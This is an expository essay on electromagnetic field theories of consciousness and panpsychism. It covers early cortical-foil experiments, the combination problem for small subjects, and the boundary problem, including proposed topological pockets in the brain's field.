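In the 1950s, most neuroscientists thought that experiments had ruled out any important role for fields. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler held that when we see a shape, electric currents in the visual cortex form a pattern with a corresponding structure. Karl Lashley, K. L. Chow and Josephine Semmes tested this in 1951 by placing strips of gold foil and gold pins in the visual cortex of monkeys. Gold conducts electricity far better than brain tissue, so it should have short-circuited the currents and distorted the pattern. The monkeys' vision seemed unaffected, and the researchers concluded that such currents were "not an important factor in cerebral integration". Hunt and MacIver blame this study for decades of neglect of field theories.

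Roger Sperry published complementary experiments on cats in 1955. In some, he inserted plates of mica, an insulator, into the visual cortex to block sideways currents. In others, he inserted wires of tantalum, a metal. The cats kept most of their ability to tell similar shapes apart.

Bruce MacIver, an anaesthesia researcher at Stanford, replied to Lashley in 2022 that the relevant fields spread through the whole tissue, so a few pieces of metal could not have removed them. That is correct, but the gold must have changed the field near it, and a theory that depends on the field's exact pattern has to explain why the monkeys saw as well as before. As for the mica, a supporter can argue that an insulator stops a current but not an electric field, and that Durand's waves crossed a gap. The comparison is imperfect because the gap contained conducting fluid and mica does not conduct.

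A better reply is that modern theories differ from Köhler's. McFadden does not claim that the field over the visual cortex is a picture of what we see, and he accepts that neurons do most of the brain's processing through synapses. A monkey with a damaged field might therefore still tell shapes apart. The experiments do count against any theory in which the field is the main means of recognising shapes, and they suggest that whatever the field contributes can survive considerable local distortion.

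These experiments do not count against Pockett's theory, because if experience has no effects, a monkey whose visual experience was badly disrupted would still press the right button. But for the same reason, no behavioural test could support her theory either.

### Strong fields from outside

A hospital MRI scanner's magnetic field is tens of thousands of times stronger than the Earth's, and the brain's own is far weaker than the Earth's, yet people in scanners still have ordinary thoughts. If experience were in the brain's electromagnetic field, we might expect a scanner to wipe it out or at least transform it.

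Supporters of field theories have three replies. The first is that a steady magnetic field has little effect on neurons, because it pushes only on moving charges, and ions in the brain move slowly. The second is that outside electric fields hardly enter the brain. According to *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review of many theories, researchers who favour the cemi theory attribute this to the high conductivity of the fluid around the brain. The third, which McFadden takes from Pockett, is that outside fields usually have the wrong frequency and strength to couple with brain rhythms, and the evidence for this is that they don't much alter the EEG.

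McFadden adds that outside fields do affect the mind when they have the right form. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, doctors send brief pulses through a coil held against the head. The pulses induce electric fields in the cortex that make neurons fire, and they can disrupt perception, movement and memory. McFadden would expect this disruption, and not coherent thoughts, because the pulses are not tuned to the brain. But nearly every theory of consciousness predicts the same results, since the pulses change what neurons do.

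These replies explain why a scanner does not disturb neurons, but they do not quite answer the original objection, which concerned the field itself. When someone is in a scanner, almost all of the total field inside their head comes from the scanner. If the experience is the total field, it should change enormously, whether or not any neuron responds.

McFadden can avoid this, since on his theory only the disturbances that can influence firing are conscious, which excludes a steady magnetic field. Pockett identifies experience with a spatial pattern whatever its effects, so she needs another reason to ignore the scanner's contribution. She could say that only variations from place to place count, and that a uniform field adds none. But a scanner also switches on fields that vary across the head while it takes pictures. She would then have to say that the pattern counts only if neurons made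 it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine producing the same pattern would produce the same experience.

### Influence on neurons and experience

It is a large step from the finding that neurons communicate through fields to McFadden's theory that the field's action on neurons is conscious thought, though he calls it "a small step." Hormones, temperature and oxygen supply also influence neurons, and nobody infers that body temperature is an experience. Neurons also influence each other through synapses, so if influencing neurons were enough to make something conscious, the argument would support the synaptic theories that McFadden rejects just as much as his own.

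The places where researchers have found ephaptic coupling also count against this step. Durand's clearest results concern slices of hippocampus in a dish, the waves of deep sleep, and epileptic seizures. Experience is absent or greatly reduced in deep sleep and in many seizures. Hunt and MacIver cite evidence of similar coupling between heart muscle cells. So the best-documented effects of these fields occur where there is little or no reason to suspect experience. McFadden can answer that these fields carry too little information to be conscious. He may be right, but then influence on neurons is at most one condition among several, and the others concern information.

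The brain's electromagnetic fields and the firing of its neurons nearly always change together, because firing produces the fields. Any correlation between experience and the field is therefore also a correlation between experience and the activity of the neurons behind it. *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* (2008) raises the question, in a section title, of whether the brain's field is a "candidate or correlate". More recordings of the usual kind won't answer it, because that would require changing the field without changing the neurons' activity.

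Pockett has suggested using a voltage clamp to test whether the brain's electromagnetic field matters to experience independently of neuronal firing. Physiologists developed the technique in the 1940s to hold the voltage across a cell's membrane at a chosen value, using a circuit that measures the voltage and supplies whatever current cancels any change. Applied to the space between neurons in the cortex, a clamp could flatten the field or impose a different pattern on it while the neurons kept firing. If the person's experience changed, the field would matter in its own right, and if it didn't, Pockett's theory would be false. Durand's cancelling circuit shows that a version of this is possible in a brain slice. Doing it in a conscious human cortex would require a very large number of electrodes and an extremely strong justification for implanting them.

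Nobody can switch off the zero-point field, so Keppler proposes using conducting plates to change the zero-point modes available to neural tissue. Two plates exclude the modes that do not fit between them, and physicists have measured the tiny force that results, known as the Casimir effect. If the tissue then lost some of its synchronised activity, that would be evidence that it had been resonating with those modes. The plates would also distort the ordinary electric fields in the tissue, as Lashley's gold did, so the researchers would have to separate the two effects. Plates exclude only wavelengths longer than about twice the distance between them, so for short wavelengths only a sliver of tissue would fit in the gap. The experiment could show that the vacuum affects neurons, but not whether it affects experience, because a sliver of tissue cannot report what it feels.

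The voltage clamp has a deeper problem that better equipment would not fix, which is that a volunteer's reports could not settle whether her experience depends on the field. Suppose researchers flatten the field in her cortex but keep every neuron firing exactly as it would have. Her speech depends on those neurons, so she will say that everything looks normal whether or not her experience has vanished. If flattening the field instead changes the firing, as it should if McFadden is right, she may report that something is wrong, but a synaptic theorist can attribute her report to the change in firing. If the researchers then restored the original firing artificially, she would again say that everything looks normal. Volunteering themselves would not help, because afterwards they would be relying on memories formed by neurons that had fired as usual.

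## How small experiences could make a large one

Even if a person's experience belongs to the brain's field, a panpsychist still has to explain how it relates to the far simpler experiences of basic matter. William James described the difficulty in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, available online at Classics in the History of Psychology). However closely a hundred feelings are packed together, he wrote, each remains the feeling it was, "ignorant of what the other feelings are and mean". If the group also had a feeling of its own, that would be a hundred-and-first feeling, which nobody could deduce from the other hundred.

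James also imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. If the men talked to one another, each might learn the sentence, but their twelve minds would still not combine into a thirteenth.

### Subjects, qualities and structure

William Seager named this the combination problem in 1995. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, divides it into three.

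The subject problem is to explain how separate subjects could combine into one. If each particle in a brain is a subject, it is unclear why there is also a single larger subject, the person, and not only the many small ones.

The quality problem is how a few basic qualities could yield experiences as different as red, sour and pain. If the basic experiences are the inner natures of mass, charge, spin and a few other properties, there should be only a handful of them. A few ingredients can combine in endless proportions, so the small number may not be the main obstacle. Coleman (2016), in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, thinks the greater difficulty is that the results are so unlike one another. It is difficult to imagine ingredients that make the smell of roses in one arrangement and the blue of the sky in another. It is also unclear what mixing feelings would mean. Red and green light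 together look yellow, but James pointed out that nobody can get a feeling of yellow by blending a feeling of red with a feeling of green. If we could, he said, introspection would quickly have settled centuries of argument about colour.

The structure problem is the problem of explaining why experience is not structured like the brain. On Russell's view, small experiences should be arranged as small physical things are, so combining them would be expected to give an experience with the layout of brain tissue. But the left half of a scene is processed on the right side of the brain and vice versa, yet we see one scene with no seam down the middle. Similarly, a patch of red looks smooth even though it corresponds to the activity of many separate cells.

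Chalmers complains that most proposed solutions address only one of these problems, usually the one about subjects. A panpsychist could solve them separately, but the solutions might be incompatible.

### Why subjects might not add up

The problem about subjects has the clearest argument behind it. Chalmers's version, which follows earlier work by Philip Goff, is aimed at constitutive panpsychism, the view that a person's experience consists of small ones:

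1. If constitutive panpsychism is true, the existence of certain small subjects with certain experiences guarantees the existence of a further, larger subject.
2. The existence of some subjects with certain experiences never guarantees the existence of a further subject.
3. So constitutive panpsychism is false.

The argument depends mainly on its second step, whose support resembles the zombie argument. We can conceive of any group of subjects existing without any other subject, so the group's existence apparently does not guarantee that another subject exists. Panpsychists who rejected physicalism because zombies are conceivable cannot easily dismiss this reasoning.

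James had a more sweeping reason, which was that no collection of things is ever really a further thing. He thought that water, for instance, is just the same atoms in a new arrangement, with new effects on our senses and on other substances. Chalmers replies that most philosophers think molecules exist whether or not anyone observes them. But the argument about subjects does not need James's premise, because someone who knew where all the hydrogen and oxygen atoms were could easily work out that there was water, while someone who knew what each of a hundred subjects felt apparently could not tell whether there was another subject.

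Coleman has also argued that subjects *cannot* combine, a stronger claim than that they need not. Gambini and Pullin summarise the reasoning in *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* (2024). A point of view consists partly in having certain experiences and not others. Suppose one subject sees only red, another sees only blue, and together they make up a subject who sees both. If the first two survive in the whole, its point of view has to include red to the exclusion of blue, blue to the exclusion of red, and the two together, which is impossible.

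Coleman's argument works only if the limits of a point of view are part of the experience. A whole can include its parts without keeping their limits. For example, two bags of flour may each weigh exactly one kilogram, but together they weigh two. Similarly, someone who sees only red need not feel the absence of blue, so the fact that they see nothing else may not be part of what they feel. Whether the limits of a point of view are part of the experience is an open question, but panpsychists can reasonably say they are not.

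### Bonding and sharing

Goff suggested that we have thought too much about the small subjects and too little about the relations between them. Perhaps one relation, which he calls phenomenal bonding, makes a larger subject out of any subjects that stand in it. When we conceive of the hundred subjects without a further one, we may be leaving this relation out. Chalmers proposes that it could be co-consciousness, the relation between two experiences that someone has together, such as the sight and sound of a door slamming.

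Coleman objects that calling subjects co-conscious describes the result we want without explaining how it comes about. He compares it to calling two things "co-punched", which tells us that somebody punched them but not who. In chemistry, he says, the nature of the atoms explains why they bond. Oxygen has a gap in its outer shell of electrons and hydrogen holds its electron loosely, so they share electrons and form water. Nothing about the nature of subjects explains why they would bond, and panpsychists introduce the bonding relation because subjects seem so unsuited to combining.

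Coleman's next point is more damaging. If we can suppose a relation that turns many subjects into one, we could just as well suppose a relation that turns things with no experience into a subject. The bonding relation would then explain the large subject without any help from the experience of the small ones. He thinks we should attribute a property to basic matter only if it helps to explain the large-scale cases, as the mass of particles helps to explain the mass of a table. By this standard, we should not suppose that there are small subjects.

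The same criticism applies to Hunt and Schooler's theory. Resonance may be the condition under which bonding happens, and it has the advantage of being measurable. But it does not make the bonding easier to understand, since two pendulums can swing in time without giving us any reason to think two subjects have become one.

One defence is that nobody understands how experiences combine. Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, points out that every theory of mind has to explain how a person's many experiences at one moment form a unity, and how they come to have structure. She suggests that we are all ignorant of some key facts about mental combination, in which case panpsychists should not be singled out. This is a fair point, but panpsychists asked us to accept experience in electrons because it would make our own experience intelligible. *Combination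 for Panpsychists* concedes that if we don't understand how experiences combine, the view "loses its edge". A physicalist can also appeal to ignorance, and doesn't have to accept that electrons have experience.

Luke Roelofs's 2019 book *Combining Minds* proposes instead that minds can overlap. A single experience can belong to two subjects if one is part of the other, so a pain that belongs to part of my brain can also be mine. This is a good answer to Coleman's exclusion argument, because the whole can have all of its parts' experiences without being limited to those of any one part. The remaining difficulty is one James identified when he distinguished having an idea of *a* and an idea of *b* from having an idea of both together. If the whole shares one part's experience of red and another's experience of blue, it has both experiences, but it does not follow that it sees red next to blue.

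Sharing experiences also makes subjects very common. *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* cites Roelofs as an exception to the usual assumption that only some large systems are conscious. Someone who accepts that every collection of matter has an experience doesn't have to explain why brains are special, but still has to explain why the subject reading this is brain-sized when so many others include almost the same matter.

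### Letting the small subjects go

James's hundred feelings are a problem only if they still exist after they combine. On the fusion view of Seager and Mørch, they don't, so there are no longer a hundred private points of view to reconcile with one big one. This is true even in Mørch's version, where, according to Goff, the particles still exist as dependent parts of the new whole.

Coleman counts fusion as emergence, not combination, because the ingredients do not survive in the result. Fusion therefore needs a brute law, as other kinds of emergent panpsychism do. The more awkward problem is that the particles do seem to survive. Hydrogen nuclei in a waking patient's head respond to an MRI scanner much as those in a bottle of water do. Goff poses a dilemma for fusion theorists. If fusing changes the basic properties of the particles, matter in a brain should obey different laws from matter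 elsewhere, and there is no sign that it does. If fusing leaves the properties unchanged, the large experience should be many tiny ones felt all at once, without structure.

Goff argues that even if the tiny experiences keep their positions when they fuse, this doesn't give the large experience its structure, because experiences can be arranged in a certain way without anyone experiencing that arrangement. Suppose I feel pain, itchiness, excitement, hunger and disappointment while hearing a buzz, and the six brain states responsible happen to form a circle. That doesn't make me experience anything circular.

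His own proposal, which he calls hybrid cosmopsychism, is meant to avoid this by starting from the top. At first there is one subject, the universe, and its experience is the inner nature of the fields that fill it. This experience is unimaginably complicated but need not involve any thought. The theory then needs two kinds of law:

1. A localisation law specifies the conditions under which a new subject appears in some part of the universe.
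2. A thinning law specifies which aspects of the universe's experience in that place the new subject takes over.

The new subject takes over the same qualities that the universe had, not copies of them. Goff illustrates this with a witch who passes her headaches to a passer-by, who then feels the same pain in her place. To illustrate thinning, he imagines someone who sees a lake with trees around it and birds overhead. If part of this experience moved to another person, one of them might be left with the lake and the other with the trees and birds. Similarly, a person would take over only the broad patterns in the field at their brain, perhaps those that neuroscientists link to consciousness, and the universe would keep the fine detail.

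Goff hopes to avoid the usual difficulty of reconciling emergent experiences with physics by proposing that only the subjects are new. The qualities that drive the fields are there all along and have the same effects whichever subject has them, so there is no reason to expect the laws of physics to change inside a brain.

This is an ingenious answer to physics, but it has two drawbacks. If the effects are the same whoever has the qualities, it makes no difference to what my body does whether a pain is mine or the universe's. The localisation law could fail and everyone would go on talking as before. Goff considers the objection that subjects would then be mere spectators, and replies that on one view qualities cannot exist without a subject to have them. That would show that a pain must have some subject, but not that it matters which subject has it.

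The other problem concerns qualities such as red. Removing the trees from a picture of a lake leaves a lake because the lake was already in the picture. Likewise, if a person sees red because red remains when other parts of the universe's experience are removed, then red was already in that experience, along with sour, itchy and whatever a bat feels when it uses sonar. This view doesn't have to explain how a few ingredients could produce all these qualities, but it has to suppose that the universe had all of them, or something that contains them, from the start.

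### Qualities without subjects

Coleman's solution is panqualityism, his version of panprotopsychism, in which basic matter has qualities but no subjects. Many philosophers find the idea of unfelt qualities incoherent. In *A Panqualityist Manifesto*, he replies that most people readily accept that a tomato is still red when everyone's eyes are closed. He adds that pains that wake us up must have existed before we felt them.

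If there are no small subjects, only qualities have to be combined, and Coleman thinks the prospects for that are better. Red and white paint make pink, and the red is still present in the sense that taking it away would change the colour. He takes seriously a worry in Lucretius, the Roman poet, who noted that a perfumer needs an odourless oil because any smell in the base would taint the perfume. Basic qualities would likewise have to show up in everything they make. Coleman suggests that all qualities, even ones as different as the smell of a rose and the blue of the sky, lie on one continuum, as colours do, and that we lack the senses that would show us the steps between some of them. Perhaps what a shark feels when it detects electric fields lies between colour and taste. Nobody can rule out such a continuum, but there is little evidence for it beyond a few cases where our own senses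 seem to blur, such as very deep drumming, which we half hear and half feel.

Coleman explains awareness with David Rosenthal's theory that a state becomes conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about being in it. A single large thought that represents many qualities at once would make them one experience. On this view, you and I are separate subjects because my thoughts can represent states of my brain but not of yours. Neither explanation relies on experience in particles.

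But awareness is now something that a brain does, so the usual objection to physicalism applies again. We can apparently conceive of a brain state that contains unfelt red, and another state that represents it, without anyone seeing red. Chalmers raises an objection of this kind, and Coleman denies that it succeeds. The objection seems at least as strong as the zombie argument that leads people to panpsychism. Wager concludes that panqualityism faces problems as serious as those it avoids.

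If Coleman is right, we are unlikely to find new kinds of experiencing beings in fields. Qualities would exist everywhere, but experience would occur only where something represents its own states. An electromagnetic field without such representation could have qualities such as colour and still experience nothing.

### Entangled subjects

The physicists Rodolfo Gambini and Jorge Pullin think the whole problem rests on an assumption from classical physics, that the properties of a whole follow from those of its parts. In *Quantum panprotopsychism and the combination problem* (Gambini and Pullin, 2024), they give a counterexample with two spinning particles. The pair can be in either of two entangled states, called the singlet and the triplet:

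singlet = (↑↓ − ↓↑)/√2

triplet = (↑↓ + ↓↑)/√2

The arrows give the spins of the two particles along some chosen direction. As with Schaffer's entangled electrons, each particle has even odds of up and down, so no test on a single particle can tell the two states apart. When both particles are measured along the same direction, the singlet state always gives opposite results. The triplet state gives opposite results along the chosen direction but the same result along any direction at right angles to it. So the states of the individual particles do not determine the state of the pair.

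Gambini and Pullin argue that when two simple subjects interact and become entangled, they lose their individuality and one new subject replaces them. If they do not interact, they remain two. On this account, Coleman's exclusion argument fails because the original points of view no longer exist. The idea resembles fusion, but has the advantage that physicists already know how entanglement works and need no new law to describe it.

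Entanglement may also help explain the variety of qualities in experience. Describing *n* entangled spins takes 2ⁿ numbers, so describing 300 takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Particles therefore have a vast range of possible states despite having few basic properties. This is a good answer to the objection that those properties are too few to account for the variety, but it does not explain why any of these states would feel like red.

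The proposal depends on entangled molecules or photons that extend across large regions of the brain and affect the neurons there, but so far nobody has found any. Max Tegmark calculated that contact with the surroundings would destroy such states in the brain far faster than neurons fire. Gambini and Pullin answer that quantum effects seem to play a part in photosynthesis and in how birds navigate, and they cite Matthew Fisher's proposal that Posner molecules could stay entangled for long enough.

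Even if Fisher is right, entanglement may combine too much into one subject. An entangled state usually breaks down because its parts become entangled with their surroundings, such as air or warm fluid. If entanglement makes one subject out of two, this contact should produce a larger subject rather than leave the parts separate. Chalmers worries that entanglement would unite the whole universe in this way. Gambini and Pullin reply that a subject lasts only from the event that puts a system into its state to the event that the system eventually produces in something else, such as a dot on a photographic plate. *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (Gambini and Pullin, 2025) suggests that in a brain the first event would be a perception and the second an act of will. The number of subjects therefore depends on when these events happen, which physicists have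 disagreed about for a century.

Entanglement gives a whole a new property, but that is not obviously the same as creating a new subject of experience. The singlet state, for example, specifies how the results of measurements on two particles are correlated. A panprotopsychist who already thinks that quantum states have an inner side can say that this state has one inner side rather than two. This is consistent with the physics, but so is the view that no subject is present.

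### From one subject to many

Cosmopsychists start with a single subject and must explain how people and animals arise from it as separate subjects. Miri Albahari named this the de-combination problem. Wager calls it the derivation problem and finds it almost identical to the combination problem. In both, a subject has to exist at the same time as the subjects that are parts of it, each with its own point of view.

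The quickest solution is that each of us *is* the universe. Chalmers discusses this idea in a passage that Qualia Computing's *Binding Quiddities* (2019) reprints. It seems to follow that there is only one conscious subject, and that you and I are the same person with the same experiences. This is hard to believe, since I can't feel your headache.

The alternative is that we are parts of the universe's mind. Coleman raises an objection to this, which he credits to James. I can sincerely wonder what you are thinking. If our experiences are all parts of the universe's experience, then the universe must also be wondering this. But it has your thoughts too, so it already knows the answer and can't sincerely wonder.

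Coleman's objection works well against a universe that thinks, but it is weaker against one whose experience is disordered, as most cosmopsychists suppose. Knowing something contradicts wondering about it, but a feeling of puzzlement in one place need not contradict a thought in another if nobody puts the two together. The universe is then a subject only in a very thin sense. James complained that nobody puts the twelve men's words together, and a cosmopsychist who answers Coleman in this way has to say much the same about the universe.

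Goff's laws avoid the problem because his universe loses the experiences that people take over. He grants that we can conceive of a conscious universe in which no people or animals are subjects, and that this is why he needs the laws. Kastrup's comparison with psychiatric patients who seem to have several personalities at least offers a real case of one mind dividing. But whatever divides these patients' minds presumably happens in their brains. Kastrup thinks brains are only how minds look from outside, so he can't explain the division that way.

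Wager suggests binocular vision as a model of how several points of view could exist at once without conflict. Each eye alone gives a slightly different view, and with both eyes open we see a single scene in depth. This shows that views can merge smoothly, but not that subjects can, because the person with two eyes was one subject from the start.

### What a continuous field changes

James's account of combination helps explain the appeal of a field. He argued that things combine only by acting on something else. Muscle fibres pull together because they are attached to one tendon, and if we cut them loose, each contracts as hard as before but they produce no joint result. Without such a medium, he wrote, "the notion of combination has no sense". The electromagnetic field seems to be this kind of medium. Thousands of neurons act on it, and in McFadden's theory it brings their information together.

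However, nothing in James's example combines in the sense that panpsychists need. The fibres act on the tendon and move it, but they do not merge in it. If neurons act on a field in this way and the field has the resulting experience, then the field was the subject all along, and any experiences the neurons had are irrelevant. James noticed that believers in the soul argued similarly that separate ideas affect a soul, which then has the combined idea. The field would take the soul's place in this argument. Unlike a soul, it can be measured, but there is only one electromagnetic field, whereas each person is supposed to have their own soul.

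A field does remove one part of the problem. If two neurons contribute 2 and 3 units to the field at some point, its strength there is 5, and the field at that moment contains no information about whether the 5 came from 2 and 3 or from 1 and 4. A panpsychist who attributes experience to the field's value therefore doesn't have to combine two small experiences at that point.

But a person's experience isn't located at a single point. It corresponds to activity across a large part of the brain, and the field's value varies from place to place. Continuity only means that neighbouring values are close. If each singer in a long row hums a note slightly higher than the last and hears only their own note, nobody hears the notes rise, however small the steps are. A continuous field has the same problem as James's twelve men, with the gaps between them filled in. If every point of a field has its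 own experience, panpsychists have more subjects to combine than they did with particles, since a region of space contains infinitely many points.

The other option is to say that the field as a whole has one experience. Then there is nothing to combine, but the theory must explain how separate people arise from that experience. Every proposal that attempts this relies on something other than the field's continuity. Goff relies on the localisation law, and Hunt and Schooler, who start from small experiences, rely on resonance. Coleman describes his universe of unfelt qualities as one structured field, and says our thoughts about our own states distinguish a person from the rest of it, like cutters that chop out a patch.

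So a field theory mostly replaces the question of how separate subjects combine into one with the question of what makes a particular region of the field a single subject. The second question may be easier, because a physical condition such as resonance could conceivably mark off a region, whereas no physical condition seems able to combine many subjects into one. But this helps only if the field already has a single experience for the condition to divide, and the field's continuity does not guarantee that it does.

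## Where one experiencing being ends and another begins

If a field has experience, something still has to mark off the part that belongs to one person. The boundary problem is to explain what makes one experience end where it does, so that there are separate subjects. It differs from the binding and combination problems, which are about how features or subjects come together. Solving those two can make the boundary problem harder. For instance, if causal contact were enough to join neurons into one subject, it would also join two people in conversation.

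Cells make up organs, organs make up bodies and bodies make up states. In a 1951 book, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked why unified consciousness appears at the level of the body, when "the cell and the organ do not as yet possess it" and the state no longer does. A micropsychist would say that cells, or at least their particles, do have experiences, but that doesn't explain why your current experience belongs to a whole person rather than to a cell or a state.

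The philosopher Gregg Rosenberg first set out the boundary problem in detail in 1998. According to *Don't forget the boundary problem!* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023), he asked "how consciousness can exist at the middle level of nature". A cell is an individual for some purposes, but it is also part of an organ, an organism, a society and an ecosystem, and which of these we treat as the individual depends on our interests. Whether someone is in pain does not depend on anybody's interests, so something else must set the boundary of an experience.

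Searle's remark about jam was a version of the same demand. In a 2013 exchange in The New York Review of Books, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi quoted his next words, "there has to be a point where my consciousness ends and yours begins", and agreed. They said their own integrated information theory allows for "my consciousness, your consciousness, but nothing in between". Searle replied that the theory still implied that a photodiode is conscious.

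### What a boundary has to do

Gómez-Emilsson works at the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a research group in San Francisco, and Percy at the University of Derby. They divide the boundary problem into five questions:

1. What makes the edge of an experience absolute rather than fuzzy?
2. Why is a person's experience not that of a cell or a brain region?
3. Why is it not that of a choir, a city or a market?
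4. Why can't people routinely feel each other's experiences?
5. How does a series of bounded moments seem like one person who lasts through the day?

They also set three requirements for a boundary. It should be the same for all observers. It should make a physical difference, because otherwise natural selection could not have favoured it. And its effects should follow from ordinary physics, as when a traffic jam limits the speed of every car in it, even though the jam is only cars reacting to their neighbours.

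The requirement about observers counts against rules that depend on exact synchrony. According to relativity, events that are simultaneous for one observer are not simultaneous for another moving past. If neurons belonged to one subject only when they fired at exactly the same moment, a doctor sitting by the bed and a nurse walking past it would disagree about which subjects were there. For neurons 10 centimetres apart and an observer at walking pace, the discrepancy is about a billionth of a billionth of a second, whereas a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second. A rule that allowed neurons to fire at slightly different times would avoid the problem, but its boundaries would be fuzzy.

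The case for looking beyond synchrony rests on the claim that experience has a hard edge. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy expect readers to recognise the edge by introspection, and they need it to be hard only some of the time. But nobody perceives such an edge. Your visual field, for example, has no black border. Introspection shows that you are aware of some things and not others, which would still be true if a few things were borderline. QRI's *Binding Problem*, a wiki article, answers that two sensations occur either together or separately, with no middle ground. That may be right, but Schwitzgebel and others who believe in borderline experience would dispute it.

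### Pockets in the electromagnetic field

A field line is a curve that follows the direction of a field from point to point. Electric field lines usually run from positive charges to negative ones, while magnetic field lines almost always close into loops. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that field lines can close around a region so that none leads out of it, much as twisting a long balloon pinches off one part from the rest. They call such a region a topological pocket and identify each pocket with one experiencing subject. While a pocket lasts, they say, the field inside cannot exchange energy or information with the field outside at the same wavelengths, though sound or X-rays could still pass through.

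Closed structures of this general kind are possible in theory. In 2008, William Irvine and Dirk Bouwmeester described solutions of Maxwell's equations in which light forms linked and knotted loops, and physicists have since made knotted optical vortices.

Topology is the study of properties that survive stretching, bending and twisting but not tearing or gluing. A rubber band remains a loop however far you stretch it. An observer moving past a field measures different lengths and times than an observer at rest, but their measurements differ only by a smooth stretching. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy conclude that both observers will find the same loops in the field and therefore the same number of subjects.

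Proponents of topological boundaries have their best evidence that topology has physical effects in magnetic reconnection in the Sun, where magnetic field lines change how they connect (Gómez-Emilsson, 2023, *The View From My Topological Pocket*). The Sun's outer layers consist of plasma, a gas of charged particles that carries magnetic field lines with it. As the plasma churns, it twists the lines, storing energy in the field. When lines running in opposite directions press together, they can break and join up differently, releasing the stored energy as a solar flare that heats plasma to millions of degrees. Related eruptions throw out trillions of kilograms of matter at thousands of kilometres a second. If the way field lines connect can have effects this large, evolution might have made use of smaller ones in brains.

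On this proposal, a brain may contain anything from dozens to billions of pockets, most with very simple, brief experiences. Rosenberg had dismissed a similar result as "panpsychism run wild". Gómez-Emilsson and Percy answer that large numbers alone are no objection, since a body also contains a vast number of atoms. They think your pocket is the one that encloses activity from your brain's immediate memory, so it includes the last few moments. The conference slides *Electromagnetic Field Topology as a Solution to the Boundary Problem of Consciousness* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2024) suggest that it is centimetres across and lasts only milliseconds. Strictly speaking, the next pocket is a new subject, but it takes in the same memories and so seems to be the same person.

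They argue that only one pocket at a time can do this, because any piece of activity can be inside only one pocket. However, according to the slides, one pocket might sit perfectly inside another. Both would then contain the same memories, and two subjects would share one person's past.

### Whether a brain could contain them

The claim that all observers find the same pockets faces two difficulties. First, a field that is purely electric for one observer is partly magnetic for another, as in Feynman's example of the two charges. Pegoraro (2012), in *Covariant form of the ideal magnetohydrodynamic "connection theorem" in a relativistic plasma*, explains the second. Physicists draw a field line at a single instant, but observers in relative motion disagree about which points belong to the same instant, so two pieces of plasma that share a field line for one observer may not share one for another.

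Pegoraro's solution is to move each piece along its own path until the two are simultaneous again for the new observer. Pegoraro (2016), in *Covariant Magnetic Connection Hypersurfaces*, puts this in four dimensions. A field line that moves with the plasma sweeps out a surface in space-time, and all observers agree on which pieces of plasma lie on the same surface. So there is a version of magnetic topology that is the same for everyone. But it depends on a condition called the ideal Ohm's law:

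E + v × B = 0

Here v is the velocity of the plasma, and the law means that a charge moving with the plasma feels no force from the field. This is nearly true over most of the Sun's outer layers because plasma conducts so well. It is not true of brain tissue, where electric fields are around 1 volt per metre, while v × B for blood flowing at a metre a second through the Earth's magnetic field is only about 0.00005 volts per metre. *Generalised relativistic Ohm's laws, extended gauge transformations and magnetic linking* (2015) looks for conditions under which a similar construction works without the ideal law, so one may still be possible for brains. Gómez-Emilsson acknowledges that he is not fully certain that every topological feature of the electromagnetic field is the same for all observers. Any disagreement would be minute at the speeds people move, but the disagreement about synchrony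 was also minute.

The comparison with solar flares has the same weakness. The Sun's plasma conducts so well that magnetic field lines are stuck to it, which lets the field store energy in tangles. Reconnection shows that topology can matter under these conditions. Brain tissue conducts far too poorly to hold field lines in this way, and a magnetic field diffuses through a head in a few billionths of a second.

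Closed field lines also don't isolate what is inside them. A current in a long straight wire produces circular magnetic field lines around it, one outside another, yet a compass across the table responds to the current. QRI's wiki article defines a pocket as the volume inside the outermost layer of looping lines, but the lines around the wire have no outermost layer. The article also treats field lines as showing how energy flows, but energy in an electromagnetic field flows at right angles to both E and B, so it crosses the lines instead of following them.

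Engineers trap electromagnetic energy in metal boxes, such as microwave ovens, and the conference slides include pictures of standing waves in a box. But the waves have to fit inside the box. A wave with the frequency of the brain's gamma rhythm, about 40 cycles a second, is 7,500 kilometres long in empty space and hundreds of metres long in brain tissue. A pocket made of the fields that neurons are known to produce would therefore need some other way of closing, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy haven't identified one.

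### Later versions of the proposal

Gómez-Emilsson's *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust* relies less on loops than on topological defects, which are places where a field has no defined direction, like the centre of a whirlpool. If you go once around that centre, the direction of the flow turns through one full circle. The number of turns is always a whole number, so a slight disturbance cannot change it from 1 to 0.9. Two opposite vortices close together can make the field around them curl back on itself and enclose a region, which would be the pocket.

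The essay argues that the experience must fill the whole pocket, with the defects only marking its edge. It rejects the idea that the experience is at the defect itself, where the whole pattern seems to come together, because packing so much detail into a tiny spot would take far shorter wavelengths than the brain uses. The essay also treats the pocket as a four-dimensional object that lasts for perhaps tens of milliseconds, which gives signals time to cross it. On this view the pocket is a single object, and dividing it into instants is only a way of describing it.

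Gómez-Emilsson also rejects any boundary drawn where a field reaches a chosen value. Only differences in electric potential have physical effects, so adding the same amount to the potential everywhere changes nothing physical. Doing so would still move a boundary drawn at zero potential, but not one based on winding numbers.

The best argument for pockets concerns splitting. Suppose a computer runs on water flowing through pipes, and someone slides a thin sheet down the middle of every pipe and gate. There are now two computers running the same computation, with no more water than before. Anyone who thinks the computation is conscious has to say whether there are now two subjects. A pocket can't be divided so easily, because putting a barrier through a vortex destroys it or creates a different arrangement.

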